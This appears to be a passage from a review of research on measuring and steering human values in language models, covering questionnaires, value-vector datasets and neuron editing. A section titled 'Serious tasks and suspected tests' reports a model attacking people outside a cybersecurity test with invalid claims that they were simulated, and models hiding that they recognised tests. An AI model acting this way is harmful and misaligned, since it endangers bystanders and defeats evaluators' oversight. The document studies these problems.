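For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras found this difference statistically significant in a single test, but could not rule out that the larger pattern was due to chance. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it worked. Most research on values inside models also relies on LLM judges, usually with no other check, so it is open to the same error.

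Contreras suggests that developers' later training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful and careful assistants without making their other behaviour match that description. Values may be different, since the study does not show that a model's rating of benevolence is as poor a guide to its behaviour as its rating of its own caution. Still, irrelevant questions can't explain why the self-reports failed to match behaviour, because the items described things that models do.

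### Serious tasks and suspected tests

The studies so far involve hypothetical choices or short pieces of writing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, recorded a case with higher stakes. During AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had no part in the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

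Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. This gap between judgment and conduct concerns avoiding harm, one of the most basic values, and it appears in models far more capable than those in the earlier experiments.

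While attacking, the model often asserted in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for saying so. One could therefore argue that it kept its values but was mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also affects results that look good. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's output is therefore a poor way to find out which answers the suspicion has affected. This is part of a wider difficulty in monitoring models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December,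 based on tests before release, that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it. AISI found that two Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised a test.

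A values questionnaire is among the easiest tests for a model to recognise. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) has a fixed format, and researchers have written about it for more than two decades. If a model's answers imitate those of a well-behaved assistant, repeating the test will only make them look more reliable.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses this problem to argue that evaluators need access to the inside of models. A model's activations may reveal that it suspects a test when its text does not. But activations recorded while a model reads an obviously artificial dilemma still show its response to an artificial dilemma, so looking inside helps most when the material resembles what the model meets in ordinary use.

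### What questionnaires are still good for

Questionnaires consistently measure how a model describes itself. These self-descriptions matter in their own right because users ask chatbots about their values and may act on the answers. Contreras offers a 100-item version of the new questionnaire for measuring self-descriptions, and advises against using it to predict behaviour.

Questionnaires also test a model's knowledge, as the Value Anchor results show. Rozen and colleagues propose that psychologists use models to simulate respondents and try out new questionnaires or hypotheses before recruiting people. This could expose a confusing item cheaply, but it could not confirm a theory of human values, because a model that has learned Schwartz's theory and its many applications may give answers that fit the theory whether or not it is true.

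For research on activations, the most relevant use of questionnaires is to compare a model's scores before and after an intervention. If the wording, the order of the items and the persona stay fixed, any change in scores must come from the intervention. If a researcher alters a direction for security and the security score rises while the other scores stay the same, the direction affects how the model answers questions about security. To learn whether it also affects what the model recommends, the researcher needs to collect open-ended answers to ordinary requests and have people rate at least a sample of them.

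## The texts used to represent each value

Building a value vector or training a probe requires two groups of texts, one in which the value is present and one in which it is absent. A questionnaire like the PVQ-40 can't supply both, because it has an average of four portraits per value and all of them describe someone who holds it. Researchers therefore have to produce hundreds of texts that express a value such as "security" and find or write others that don't. They call the first group positive and the second negative, referring only to whether the value is present.

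The vector is the difference between the groups, so the negative texts shape it as much as the positive ones do. Su and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write all the texts in a collection called ValueInsight. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, also used GPT-4o, but had it write matched pairs. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, gathered statements from psychological questionnaires. Abootorabi and colleagues combined some of those statements with people's arguments about public issues from the dataset Touché23-ValueEval. Han and colleagues started with requests that real users had typed into chatbots.

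| Collection | Origin of the texts | Size | Contrast | Source of the labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueInsight | GPT-4o | 640 descriptions, 15,000 questions | A person with the value, a person with the opposite outlook | The prompt | Hand-editing of example descriptions |
| Matched pairs | GPT-4o | 100 pairs for each of ten values | Acting on the value, acting against it | The prompt | Three people approved 95% to 99% of 200 texts |
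| ValueBench | 44 questionnaires | 453 traits and values | Statements for and against, mostly unpaired | The questionnaires' designers | Expert authorship |
| Touché23-ValueEval | Arguments from six domains | 9,324 arguments | None | Three crowdworkers per argument | The labels themselves |
| Combined set | The two collections above, plus answers written by models | 26,428 questions with two answers | An answer based on the value, a counter-argument | The original labels, with Gemini 3 Flash for ValueBench | 89% of 100 generated answers valid |
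| Real requests | Users' requests, answered by the model under study | 26,334 requests | Value expressed, value not expressed | GPT-4o-mini | 91.5% agreement with people |

### From a keyword to a question

Su and colleagues built ValueInsight to find neurons linked to values. They arranged the abstract terms from Schwartz's older questionnaire in a tree, with the four higher-order groups at the top, the ten values below them and keywords such as "creativity" and "wealth" at the bottom. They report 57 keywords, but their published list contains 50 different ones.

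Su and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of keywords related to a value and asked for two descriptions in the second person, one of someone who holds the value and one of someone with the opposite outlook. One keyword is "family security", which belongs to the value of security and therefore to the higher-order group conservation. Each description had to be at least 50 words long and avoid both the keywords and the name of the value. A much shorter, invented example of a pair is "You keep six months' wages in the bank so that your children never have to worry" and "You moved the family three times last year because staying put felt dull". The researchers edited the first descriptions by hand, then used them as examples when they asked for 80 of each kind. This gave 160 descriptions for each of the four higher-order groups, or 640 in total.

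GPT-4o wrote the 15,000 questions, ten for each pairing of one of 50 keywords with one of 30 everyday topics, such as family or the environment. The topics came from UltraChat, a collection of chat data organised by topic. Each question was a dilemma of at least 100 words that could ask only what the reader thinks or would do, and had to avoid loaded words such as "honest". For "family security", a dilemma might describe someone who has just bought a house near their parents when a friend offers them a share in a business overseas.

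GPT-4o then revised the questions. Su and colleagues describe this step as a check for judgmental tone, cultural sensitivities and emotional wording, but in their published prompt they mainly ask GPT-4o to make each question a better measure of the value. They do not report having people rate the finished questions or descriptions.

The model under study reads a description, a question, and an instruction to forget who it is and adopt the outlook described. Both positive and negative descriptions are paired with questions, so the questions' subject matter should not differ between the two groups. The ban on keywords also makes it harder to tell the groups apart by the value's name alone.

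But the model plays both contrasted roles on instruction, and it can do so just by understanding their descriptions. Su and colleagues' objection to earlier datasets therefore also applies to their own. The collection is also coarse, since it contrasts the four groups of values rather than the ten individual values. The keywords "pleasure" and "enjoying life" appear under both openness to change and self-enhancement, so the two groups share some material. Su and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

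### Contextual bias and matched pairs

Jin and colleagues found that when a model is simply asked for texts about a value, many of them share a topic that has little to do with the value. They asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that embody security in Schwartz's sense and 100 that express resistance to it, then listed the 25 most frequent words in each group, leaving out common words such as "the". Twenty-two of the words on the positive list, including "online", "digital" and "financial", were not on the negative list. The words found only on the negative list included "social", "individual" and "policies".

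One of these two groups is largely about computers and money, so a classifier can separate them without detecting security in Schwartz's sense. Steering with the resulting vector may make the model recommend antivirus software. Jin and colleagues call this contextual bias.

To remove it, they changed how GPT-4o wrote both groups. They asked for positive texts on a wide variety of themes, using four prompts that combined first or third person with statements or questions. Each prompt produced 25 texts, for a total of 100 per value. They then gave GPT-4o the finished texts and had it write a negative partner for each one, with the same grammar and setting as far as possible but a protagonist who acts in the opposite way. An invented pair might be:

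- Maya turned down the job abroad and kept the post with a pension, and her family was glad of the steady income.
- Maya turned down the post with a pension and took the job abroad, and her family was glad of the change.

The prompt also included an instruction to justify the protagonist's behaviour in the negative text. Without it, GPT-4o might have written all the negative texts with a hint of disapproval, and the vector would partly capture the difference between praise and blame.

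With matched pairs, only 8 of the 25 most frequent positive words were missing from the negative list. "Financial" and "family" now appeared in both lists. The words found only in positive texts included "safe", "secure" and "peace", while "freely" and "unpredictability" appeared only in negative texts. A security vector should reflect these differences. However, the count covers only the most common words for one value.

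The final vector for security may still reflect some of the word's computing sense. Jin and colleagues translated their final vectors back into tokens to see which words each one promotes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For security, the top ten tokens included "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "/security", which look like fragments of software instructions. This is weak evidence, because odd fragments appear for most of the values.

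Three people checked ten pairs for each value, 200 texts in all, and approved 98%, 99% and 95% of them. They judged whether each text fitted the value, or the opposite of the value, that it was meant to express. This is much easier than choosing one of ten values for an unlabelled text, as the annotators of the Russian texts had to do. A text can pass this check and still express a second value as strongly as the intended one.

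Jin and colleagues say 100 pairs are enough for every value they tested, but some values are more sensitive than others to having fewer pairs. When they used only 80 of the pairs with one Qwen model, steering towards hedonism and stimulation worked as well as before. For achievement and power, the success rate fell by about 13% to 40%, so those vectors probably depend on the particular texts as well as on the value.

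### Texts that people wrote

Psychologists have written statements about values for decades, and those statements come with expert labels. Ren and colleagues collected them from 44 questionnaires, reworded them in the first person, as in "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life," and marked each as endorsing or opposing the trait it measures. To test models, they had a language model turn each statement into a request for advice, such as whether to adopt a clearly structured way of life, and collected the tested models' free-form answers. GPT-4 Turbo then rated each answer from 0 to 10 by how far it leaned towards yes. For statements that oppose the trait, the researchers subtracted the rating from 10.

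"Value" is used very broadly here. The 453 dimensions include personality traits such as sociability and beliefs such as fate determinism, which are not on Schwartz's circle. The statements also rarely come in matched pairs, because their designers wanted to measure people and did not need two versions of the same sentence.

The Touché23-ValueEval arguments are closer to ordinary writing. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, they come from six domains, including religious texts, newspaper editorials and online platforms for public debate. Three crowdworkers read each argument and marked which of 54 specific values it draws on. These values fall into 20 categories: Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus objectivity, which means seeking truth and an unbiased view of the world. Johannes Kiesel and colleagues proposed this list in 2022 and placed objectivity between tolerance and independent thought.

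Each argument has a conclusion and a premise, for example "We should ban fireworks" and "They frighten animals and pollute rivers" (an invented case). Abootorabi and colleagues turned the conclusion into a question and used the premise as the positive answer for a value, which in this example is protecting nature. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, then wrote a negative answer using one of six strategies. These were to dispute the cost or practicality of the proposal, contest the facts, cite a case that turned out differently, point to side effects in another area, claim that existing institutions already handle the problem, or deny that the value applies. A negative answer to the fireworks question might be that a ban would cost more to enforce than it could save.

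ValueBench contributed only 911 of the 26,428 items. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, matched ValueBench's statements to the 20 values, and Abootorabi and colleagues kept only the clear matches. When an item had only one of its two answers, a Qwen model supplied the other.

The resulting set is large and relies mostly on human labels. Abootorabi and colleagues describe its negative answers as value-neutral, but these all argue against the proposal, while the positive answers support it. The vector may therefore partly encode agreement and disagreement. In the Touché part, people wrote the positive answers and a model wrote the negative ones, so the vector may also encode the difference between human and machine prose. A counter-argument can also appeal to a value. For example, someone who objects to a fireworks ban because it would destroy jobs is appealing to security.

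Abootorabi and colleagues tested for some of these problems. They kept the lengths similar, with an average of 22 tokens for the human answers and 27 for the generated ones. They also had a Gemma model paraphrase every question and both answers, then repeated their main analysis. The results were similar, so writing style is unlikely to explain them. However, paraphrasing does not change whether an answer agrees or disagrees. They also manually checked 100 generated answers and judged 89% valid. The most common faults were that an answer still expressed the value or hardly differed from the positive one. They checked only five answers per value, too few to tell which values have the worst texts.

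The values are also unevenly represented. Personal security has 3,018 items, while hedonism has 296 and interpersonal conformity 336. The main experiments even this out by using 200 items per value. But Abootorabi and colleagues also report a second sample of 200 per value that shares no items with the first. The two samples together would require 400 items per value, and the published counts for hedonism and interpersonal conformity are lower than that.

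### Answers to real requests

Han and colleagues took their 26,334 requests from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They kept only opening messages related to Schwartz's values. The model under study answers these messages and GPT-4o-mini sorts the answers into two groups, so both groups are the model's own writing. This collection is therefore the closest to ordinary use.

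This method also does not control for topic. One published example of an answer that expresses achievement responds to a user who wants a higher salary, while the example that does not express it responds to a user who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. The two answers differ in their attitude to success, but also in topic, since one is about pay and the other is about self-esteem. Averaging over thousands of answers removes accidental differences in topic, but people who ask about salaries will still usually get answers about success.

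For prompted value expression, Han and colleagues use the same requests and sort the answers in the same way. Here, the negative group contains answers where the judge found no sign of the value despite the system prompt, perhaps because the request gave the model little chance to express it.

To check GPT-4o-mini's decisions, three people labelled 300 items and agreed with it 91.5% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 85.0% for self-direction to 98.3% for universalism.

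Han and colleagues test their vectors on separate material, including Value Portrait, a set of 284 items from the same group's earlier work. Each item pairs a real user's request with a model's response and is tagged with the values it relates to. The model under test rates how close the response is to its own thinking on a six-point scale. This format resembles the PVQ, but the content comes from chatbot conversations.

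Jing Yao and colleagues built the Value FULCRA dataset on Schwartz's theory and used it to train models towards chosen values. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on it for comparison with steering, but did not use it to compute their vectors.

### How the negative texts change the vector

The datasets use different kinds of negative text, and each gives the word "security" a somewhat different meaning. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and the positive answer is "Stay, because the pension protects your family." Suppose also that the activation has only three numbers. The first measures talk of safety and the second measures talk of excitement. The third is 1 for advice to stay, −1 for advice to leave and 0 for neither. The positive answer has the activation (2, 0, 1). Subtracting different negative answers gives different vectors:

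| Contrast | Negative answer | Its activation | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite value | "Leave, because you will never be bored again." | (0, 2, −1) | (2, −2, 2) |
| Neutral answer | "Compare the two contracts line by line." | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Counter-argument | "Leave, because your office is about to move." | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Value not expressed | An even mix of the first two answers | (0, 1, −0.5) | (2, −1, 1.5) |

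All four vectors increase talk of safety by the same amount. The first also reduces talk of excitement by that amount, so "security instead of stimulation" would be a more accurate name for it. The third does not affect talk of excitement, but it increases advice to stay more than the neutral contrast does. Real activations do not have such tidy coordinates, but the subtraction works the same way.

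ValueInsight and the matched pairs contrast a value with its opposite, as in the first row. The combined set uses counter-arguments. Han and colleagues use the contrast in the last row, and its meaning depends on how many of the negative answers oppose the value and how many are neutral about it. Their rating prompt distinguishes these two kinds of answer. Their published negative example for achievement clearly opposes the value, since it tells the user to stop tying their worth to productivity. If most of the negative answers are like this one, the vector will resemble the one in the first row.

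The choice of negative texts matters most for tests of Schwartz's circle. If the negative texts for security show people who enjoy freedom and unpredictability, the security vector will tend to point away from stimulation. A finding that security is opposite stimulation would then partly reflect the instructions given to GPT-4o. Neutral answers avoid this problem, but they are hard to write because even advice to compare contracts is cautious.

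Subtracting the average vector from each value's vector removes any component that all the vectors contain in equal amounts, which could include agreement with a proposal. Abootorabi and colleagues do this before they compare values. The subtraction does not remove differences in agreement between values, which could arise if, for example, arguments about nature are more often for a proposal and arguments about tradition are more often against one.

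Contrasting a value with its opposite is a reasonable choice for steering, since a person who wants cautious advice rarely also wants thrilling advice. It is less suitable for finding which part of the activation represents security itself.

### Texts that express several values

Most arguments draw on more than one value. Someone who opposes a nuclear plant because an accident would poison the region is concerned with personal safety, the stability of society and the natural environment. Abootorabi and colleagues create one item for each combination of an argument and a value, so this argument would be a positive text for each of the three values. They have 25,517 items from 9,324 arguments, which implies an average of at least 2.7 values per argument.

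Sharing texts between values makes their vectors more similar. If two values have half of their positive texts in common, half of each average comes from identical words. Values that people often invoke together will share the most texts, and these are likely to include neighbours on the circle. The similarity between two vectors therefore partly reflects how crowdworkers labelled people's arguments, not just how the model represents the values. Abootorabi and colleagues accordingly describe each vector as an aggregate direction for its target value and do not claim that it represents that value alone.

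They also built a sample that prioritizes arguments with a single label. Some values had too few of these, so only about half of the arguments in the final sample have one label. With this sample, correlations with the circle generally fell, but the main differences between steering methods remained.

Texts written to represent a particular value can also express others, but they have no labels to show this. One of Jin and colleagues' test questions for achievement asks whether Mark should invest in a risky venture that could greatly improve his financial status. A yes could express achievement, but it could equally express power, which includes wealth, or stimulation, which includes a taste for risk. Another question asks whether to pursue high performance at work even if it harms one's health, and health is a keyword for security in ValueInsight. Any realistic dilemma involves a competing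 value, so researchers would do better to record all the values in a text than to look for texts with only one.

### One company's models as writer and judge

OpenAI's models wrote much of the text in these datasets and judged some of the test results. GPT-4o wrote ValueInsight and the matched pairs. It also wrote the questions Jin and colleagues used to test their vectors, and judged whether the steered answers favoured the right value. Han and colleagues tested theirs partly on dilemmas written by GPT-4o, keeping 2,973 of 3,000 after a manual check. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers and judged the results.

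When one model fills all these roles, a mistaken idea of a value can go unnoticed at every stage. Schwartz limits benevolence to people one is close to, but Jin and colleagues' prompt describes it as showing "kindness, generosity, and concern for others", which could just as well include strangers. Most of the top tokens for the resulting vector are forms or fragments of "volunteer". Volunteers often help strangers, which is closer to universalism. If the judge also counts volunteering as benevolence, the vector will score well in the test even though it represents something other than Schwartz's value.

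Two studies compared their model judges with people. In Jin and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human labellers about the target value for 94% of 300 answers. In Ren and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo and human annotators agreed on which answers scored higher in 80% of sampled cases. These checks show that the models judge much as ordinary readers do. They are weaker evidence that the texts match Schwartz's definitions, because an ordinary reader may also think of volunteering as benevolence.

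Han and colleagues also had two of Alibaba's Qwen models and another OpenAI model judge which of two answers expressed a value more strongly. These judges' agreement with GPT-4o-mini was only moderate (0.43 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. Abootorabi and colleagues built their set with models from Google and Alibaba instead of OpenAI. But Gemma-4-26B both wrote the negative answers and filtered out the poor ones, and some of the models the team studied belong to the same families as the models that wrote the texts.

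A more direct test would compute two security vectors in the same model, one from Jin and colleagues' matched pairs and one from the Touché arguments. The two collections have different authors, topics and contrasts, so if the vectors pointed in similar directions, patterns in GPT-4o's writing could not explain the similarity.

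## Neurons linked to particular values

In November 2025, Su and colleagues published ValueLocate, a method that uses ValueInsight's contrasting descriptions. They select neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of description, then change those neurons' activations to see whether the model's answers express the value more or less strongly.

### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

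Each prompt consists of a description and a question. For every neuron, Su and colleagues add up the activations on all the tokens of the prompt and count the neuron as active if the total is above zero. They do this separately for each of the four higher-order groups and calculate

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

Here p⁺ is the share of prompts containing the value's description that activate the neuron, and p⁻ is the same share for prompts containing the opposite description. Neurons with a δ of 0.03 or more count as supporting the value, and those with −0.03 or less as opposing it. A lower threshold selects more neurons and shifts the answers further, but makes the text worse. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, text quality levelled off at a threshold of about 0.03.

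In each layer of that model, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons (at most 57) pass the threshold. For all four groups, most of these neurons are near layer 15 of 32.

ValueLocate closely follows an earlier method for personality traits. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions as, for example, an extravert and an introvert, and subtracted each neuron's activity rate in one role from its rate in the other. But they measured activity over the tokens of the model's answers, not whole prompts, and required a difference of 10 points. In a Llama model of the same size, about 20,000 neurons met this threshold for each trait, mostly in the deeper layers.

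Oddly, more than ten times as many neurons passed the stricter threshold. The unit of counting probably explains much of this. The usual activation function in Llama models can give large positive values but never goes below about −0.28, so one token with an activation of 3 outweighs ten tokens at the minimum. In a prompt of 150 words or more, many neurons will have a positive total whichever description the model reads. The number of "value neurons" and their position in the model therefore depend partly on how researchers count.

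Some of the selected neurons may also have passed by chance. Suppose the model reads each of ValueInsight's roughly 3,750 questions per group once with each kind of description. If every neuron were active half the time, about 1% of them, or roughly 130 per layer, would show a difference of at least 3 percentage points by chance. The real number must be lower, because many neurons are active in nearly all prompts or nearly none. But since at most 57 neurons pass, even a much lower number would matter.

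### Amplifying some neurons and switching off others

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues change the activation a of each selected neuron as follows:

- supporting neurons (δ ≥ 0.03): new activation = a × (1 + γδ)
- opposing neurons (δ ≤ −0.03): new activation = min(0, a)

The scaling factor γ is 2 in the main experiments. All other neurons keep their activations. To weaken the value, the researchers swap the two rules. The table shows the rules applied to three invented neurons, each with an activation of 2.0.

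| Neuron | Active with the value's description | Active with the opposite description | δ | Activation after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 62% | 57% | 0.05 | 2.0 × 1.10 = 2.2 |
| Neutral | 61% | 60% | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Opposing | 57% | 62% | −0.05 | 0 |

The supporting and opposing neurons are mirror images, but the supporting neuron gains 0.2 while the opposing one loses 2.0. The supporting neuron would need a δ of 0.5 to gain 2.0. An opposing neuron past the threshold loses all its positive activation, however small its δ, while a supporting neuron at the threshold gains only 6%.

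The arithmetic suggests that suppression causes most of the change in the model's answers, but Su and colleagues do not test the two halves of the edit separately. They do vary γ, which affects only the amplification, and the scores rise as γ grows, so amplification contributes something. Setting γ to 0 and comparing the result with the unedited model would show how much suppression contributes. If it causes most of the effect, then a model "steered towards tradition" is mainly a model that has lost some of the activity associated with rejecting tradition.

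Related work doesn't settle the question. Deng and colleagues suppress opposing neurons in the same way, but strengthen supporting neurons by adding a fixed amount. For a neuron with a δ of 0.10, they add about half of its near-maximum activation, even on tokens where it would otherwise be silent. ValueLocate multiplies the activation instead, so a silent neuron stays silent. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) tests boosting and suppression separately for psychological concepts. Boosting gave a probe a clear signal, and suppression reduced the influence of the competing concept. But that experiment changed the top 30% of concept-selective neurons in a layer, a much larger intervention.

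### Scores on four models

Su and colleagues tested four open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each answered 100 ValueInsight questions for each value group, and an LLM judge scored how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. The scoring method, G-EVAL, uses the probability that the judge assigns to each mark:

score = Σ (probability of the mark × the mark)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is 4.1. The researchers averaged ten runs for each answer. Each cell in the table lists the score after strengthening the value, followed by the score after weakening it.

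| Model | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.68 / 2.21 | 4.60 / 2.30 | 4.15 / 1.86 | 4.08 / 1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.65 / 2.45 | 4.65 / 2.38 | 4.22 / 2.13 | 4.22 / 1.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.55 / 2.40 | 4.78 / 2.52 | 4.35 / 2.07 | 4.28 / 1.31 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 4.80 / 2.02 | 4.65 / 2.29 | 4.18 / 1.40 | 4.15 / 1.18 |

The two directions differ by 2 to 3 points on a scale that spans only 4. The score tables leave out the unedited model. A score of 4.60 for self-transcendence would show little effect from the editing if the model already scored 4.50, which is quite possible for an assistant trained to be kind and helpful.

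The random-neuron control partly fills this gap. The researchers edited 10 to 50 value neurons and the same number of randomly chosen ones. Scores rose steadily as they edited more value neurons but hardly changed as they edited more random ones, so the effect does depend on which neurons they edit. But the control is weak, because many random neurons are barely active on a given text and changing them does little. A stronger control would edit equally active neurons selected with the same subtraction for an unrelated contrast, such as formal and casual speakers.

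Su and colleagues compared ValueLocate with three selection methods that other researchers had designed for different purposes, such as finding neurons for factual knowledge or for particular tasks. On ValueInsight questions, ValueLocate was best at strengthening values in 14 of 16 combinations of model and value group, with one tie and one loss, and best at weakening them in 14 of 16. But the strongest of the other methods, CGVST, which selects neurons by how gradients change at special tokens, moved Llama-3.1-8B's scores about four fifths as far as ValueLocate did. If a method that was not designed for values works nearly as well, ValueLocate has probably not found the only neurons that can shift these answers.

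Su and colleagues attribute the loss for self-enhancement in Gemma to the hedonism keywords that self-enhancement shares with openness to change. This overlap can't explain every loss, because ValueLocate also lost to CGVST when weakening self-transcendence in Qwen, and self-transcendence does not include hedonism.

The researchers repeated the test with items from the PVQ-40 and ValueBench. In all 16 combinations, the score after strengthening is 0.12 or 0.13 lower on the PVQ-40 than on ValueInsight, and 0.06 or 0.07 lower on ValueBench. Differences between short portraits, psychologists' statements and long dilemmas would normally be less uniform. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer not to treat the two extra datasets as independent confirmation.

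### Selecting neurons by what they write

A neuron may respond to a description of a value without adding anything related to that value to the residual stream. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents NeVA, a method that selects neurons by their output directions rather than by what they respond to.

They start with Jin and colleagues' matched pairs of texts. On 70% of them, they train a probe for each layer to tell texts that express the value from texts that oppose it. The probe's weights form a direction W in the residual stream. The researchers keep only probes that classify more than 95% of the remaining texts correctly. For each neuron, they then compute the cosine of the angle between its output direction and W:

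s = cos(w_out, W)

The cosine is 1 if the neuron writes exactly in the value's direction, −1 if it writes in the opposite direction, and 0 if the two are at a right angle. NeVA selects the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest cosines, ignoring the sign. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gives about 430 neurons per layer in up to 16 middle layers, far more than ValueLocate selects. The researchers fixed the percentage in advance, so they would get about 430 per layer even if no neurons were strongly aligned with the value. They also chose the range of layers, partly because edits to the last layers damaged fluency, so their results are not independent evidence that values are located in a model's middle layers.

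The edit is

new activation = a × (1 + sign(a) × sign(s) × β)

with β usually set to 0.9. The four possible cases show how it works:

| Neuron writes | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Along the value's direction | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Along the value's direction | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Against the value's direction | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Against the value's direction | −0.2 | −0.38 |

Amplification and suppression are equally strong in NeVA, unlike in ValueLocate. Every change pushes the residual stream towards the value. A neuron that writes against the value pushes towards it when its activation becomes more negative, so the last row counts as an improvement. Together, the changes to one layer form a steering vector whose size and exact direction depend on the text, so NeVA is closer to ordinary steering than the phrase "neuron-level editing" suggests.

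Yang and colleagues tested the edit on 100 questions per value, such as whether David should help a friend move if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer favoured the target value, and the share that did is the control success rate. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NeVA had the highest rate for all ten values, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent. For achievement, NeVA raised the rate from 6% to 52%. ConVA, Jin and colleagues' method of steering with value vectors, reached 28%, though Yang and colleagues left out its component that decides when to steer. Editing 5% of the neurons instead of 3% raised NeVA's rate to 64% but reduced fluency from 98% to 93%. Editing randomly selected neurons left the rates close to those of the unedited model.

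The models lost little general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.7% to 64.1%, the same as with ConVA. The other two models' scores changed by 0.2 points or less.

### Value leakage

Steering towards one value often strengthens others too. Yang and colleagues call this value leakage and measure it as the rise in another value's control success rate. A fall counts as zero. Because some values are easier to strengthen than others, they divide the leak by the rise that the method achieves when it targets the affected value directly:

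leakage ratio from A to B = (rise in B when editing for A) / (rise in B when editing for B)

Suppose an unedited model favours power in 10% of its answers. Editing for power alone raises the rate to 50%, and editing for achievement alone raises it to 30%. The leak from achievement to power is 20 points and the direct gain is 40, so the ratio of leak to gain is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that editing for a different value raises the rate more than editing for power does.

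Yang and colleagues report an average ratio of 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA, a reduction of about 40%. The 90 individual ratios in their published heatmap do average 0.40 for NeVA, but they average only 0.58 for ConVA, which makes the reduction about 31%. Averaging the heatmap for each affected value shows where the difference comes from:

| Affected value | ConVA | NeVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1.33 | 0.51 |
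| Conformity | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| Tradition | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Stimulation | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Power | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Universalism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Achievement | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Benevolence | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Self-direction | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Security | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Hedonism and conformity account for most of ConVA's disadvantage. Without these two values, the average ratio is 0.41 for ConVA and 0.39 for NeVA. ConVA seems to have barely strengthened either value when it targeted them, so even a modest leak gives a large ratio. For instance, three of its ratios for conformity are 3.25, which a leak of 13 points and a direct gain of 4 would produce. For benevolence and security, NeVA leaks considerably more than ConVA.

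The ratio also makes a stronger method look more selective. When targeting achievement, NeVA raised it by 46 points and ConVA by 22. Multiplying these gains by the ratios in the table gives average leaks into achievement of about 12 points for NeVA and 8 for ConVA. NeVA leaks less for each point gained, but it is the worse choice for someone who wants to edit another value without changing achievement.

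Yang and colleagues also report that 57% to 63% of NeVA's leakage stays within the same higher-order group. They give 61% for self-transcendence, but the heatmap does not support that figure. Edits for universalism cause 20% of the leakage into benevolence, and edits for benevolence cause 22% of the leakage into universalism, so the figure for the whole group must lie between 20% and 22%.

Some of the leakage may come from the test itself. The judge is told to count an answer as favouring the value only if it does not weigh pros and cons, and unedited chatbots usually weigh them. In all five test questions printed in the paper, "yes" favours the target value. An edit that made the model blunter or more agreeable could therefore raise the scores for several values at once. This cannot be the whole explanation, because editing for power raised no other value's score. Adding questions where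 "no" favours the value would show how much this matters.

Another problem is that the published judge prompt for achievement also tells the judge to look for "a strong preference for security". The largest leak into achievement, about 37 points, comes from the edit for security. If Yang and colleagues scored the answers with this wording, some of that leak is an artefact. But edits for security also leak heavily into benevolence, tradition and conformity, so the leak into achievement may be partly real.

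### Values or role-play?

Su and colleagues conclude that they have established a causal relationship between neurons and value representations. In their experiments, changing these neurons changed the model's answers. It is less clear whether the neurons help make the model favour a value in ordinary use, because of how the researchers found them.

ValueLocate prompts the model to forget who it is and adopt the outlook described, so the selected neurons distinguish one assigned character from another. A model can keep track of a character's values without favouring them itself. Su and colleagues also define the activation total over only the description and the question, not the answer, so a neuron could pass the threshold just by responding to what the description says.

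There are two reasons to think these neurons do more than support role-play. First, both descriptions come with the instruction to adopt a character, so neurons that support role-play in general should be equally active in both cases and cancel out in the subtraction. The neurons that remain should relate to the content of the character. Second, editing the neurons shifts the model's answers even though the test prompts don't describe a value, so the neurons affect what the model writes even when no one has assigned it a value.

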